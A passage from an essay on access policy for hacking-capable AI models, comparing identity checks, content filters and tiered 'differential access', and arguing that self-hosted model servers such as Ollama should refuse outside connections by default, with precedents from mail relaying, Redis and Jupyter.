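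Other people have no ID that the provider accepts, or live in a country it does not serve. A provider can let a university or employer vouch for people without a suitable ID, but it can help people in excluded countries only by changing its policy on where it operates. For them, an ID check makes an existing ban harder to get around, and the Chinese researchers who buy resold access would be among the first affected.

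The opposite policy is to ask nobody for a name and rely on content filters. This keeps the service open to all these people, and it works best for dangerous requests that almost nobody has a good reason to make. It works badly for hacking, because defenders blocked by the filter would have no way to show that they deserve an exception. Filtering also reduces privacy, because the provider has to examine every prompt. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users in a way that monitoring model training does not.

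Differential access is a strategy that falls between these policies. It gives defenders better access to hacking abilities than attackers get. A developer first judges how dangerous a model's abilities are. It offers low-risk abilities to everyone and promotes them to defenders, gives riskier ones only to people it has checked, and limits the most dangerous to a select few. OpenAI and Anthropic already follow parts of this approach with their restricted cyber models.

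Differential access also involves deciding who most needs protection, which is often not the organization best able to pass a check. A small hospital may face ransomware but have no one who could use an advanced model safely, so giving it an account would achieve little. A security company with access could protect many such hospitals. For the most dangerous models, the operator could itself attack a customer's network with permission and report the weaknesses, so that the customer never needs access to the model.

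Some Internet providers made a similar compromise when they blocked port 25 only for home customers. That block was easy to define, but nobody can separate the dangerous part of programming from the rest as clearly. If an AI provider defines the dangerous part too broadly, ordinary programmers have to identify themselves and the policy becomes an identity check for nearly everyone.

Providers also have to keep updating which abilities they restrict. Once an open-weight model offers a restricted ability, attackers can use that model without being verified, and the check mostly delays defenders. Open-weight models currently trail frontier models by about half a year in hacking, so a provider would need to review its restrictions several times a year and be willing to drop some. Companies that have built a verification system may find it easier to add restrictions than to remove them.

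Of the three policies, checks for dangerous abilities seem to offer the best tradeoff for hacking, if they stay narrow. Limits on anonymous accounts or tokens can provide most of the protection needed against spam and other bulk abuse.

### Model servers that start closed

Making self-hosted software refuse strangers by default does not reduce the public's anonymity. The owner of a private model server needs to recognize only a few people or machines, and a shared password is enough for that. This measure also has the most direct precedent in mail, because Sendmail 8.9 turned off open relaying by default in new installations and required nothing from the people who wrote to their users.

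Ollama restricts access only partly. An ordinary installation by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but it has no login for owners who open it to a second computer. Changing where the program listens is a harder fix for the official Docker package, because a program inside a container usually has to accept outside connections to be useful. It therefore needs another way to distinguish its owner from strangers.

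Ollama could create a key the first time an owner allows outside connections, and require it from every other machine. Other programs already restrict access by default. The database program Redis now accepts only local connections until its owner sets a password or turns this protection off. Since 2016, Jupyter, a program that lets people run code from a web browser, has created a random token when it starts and refused visitors without it.

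The developers' reluctance to require a key is understandable, because existing programs that connect to Ollama without one would stop working. The consultant who added anti-relay rules to a client's server in 1998 had to remove them for much the same reason. Ollama could avoid most of the disruption by requiring a key only on new installations, but the thousands of servers already open would stay open until their owners replaced them.
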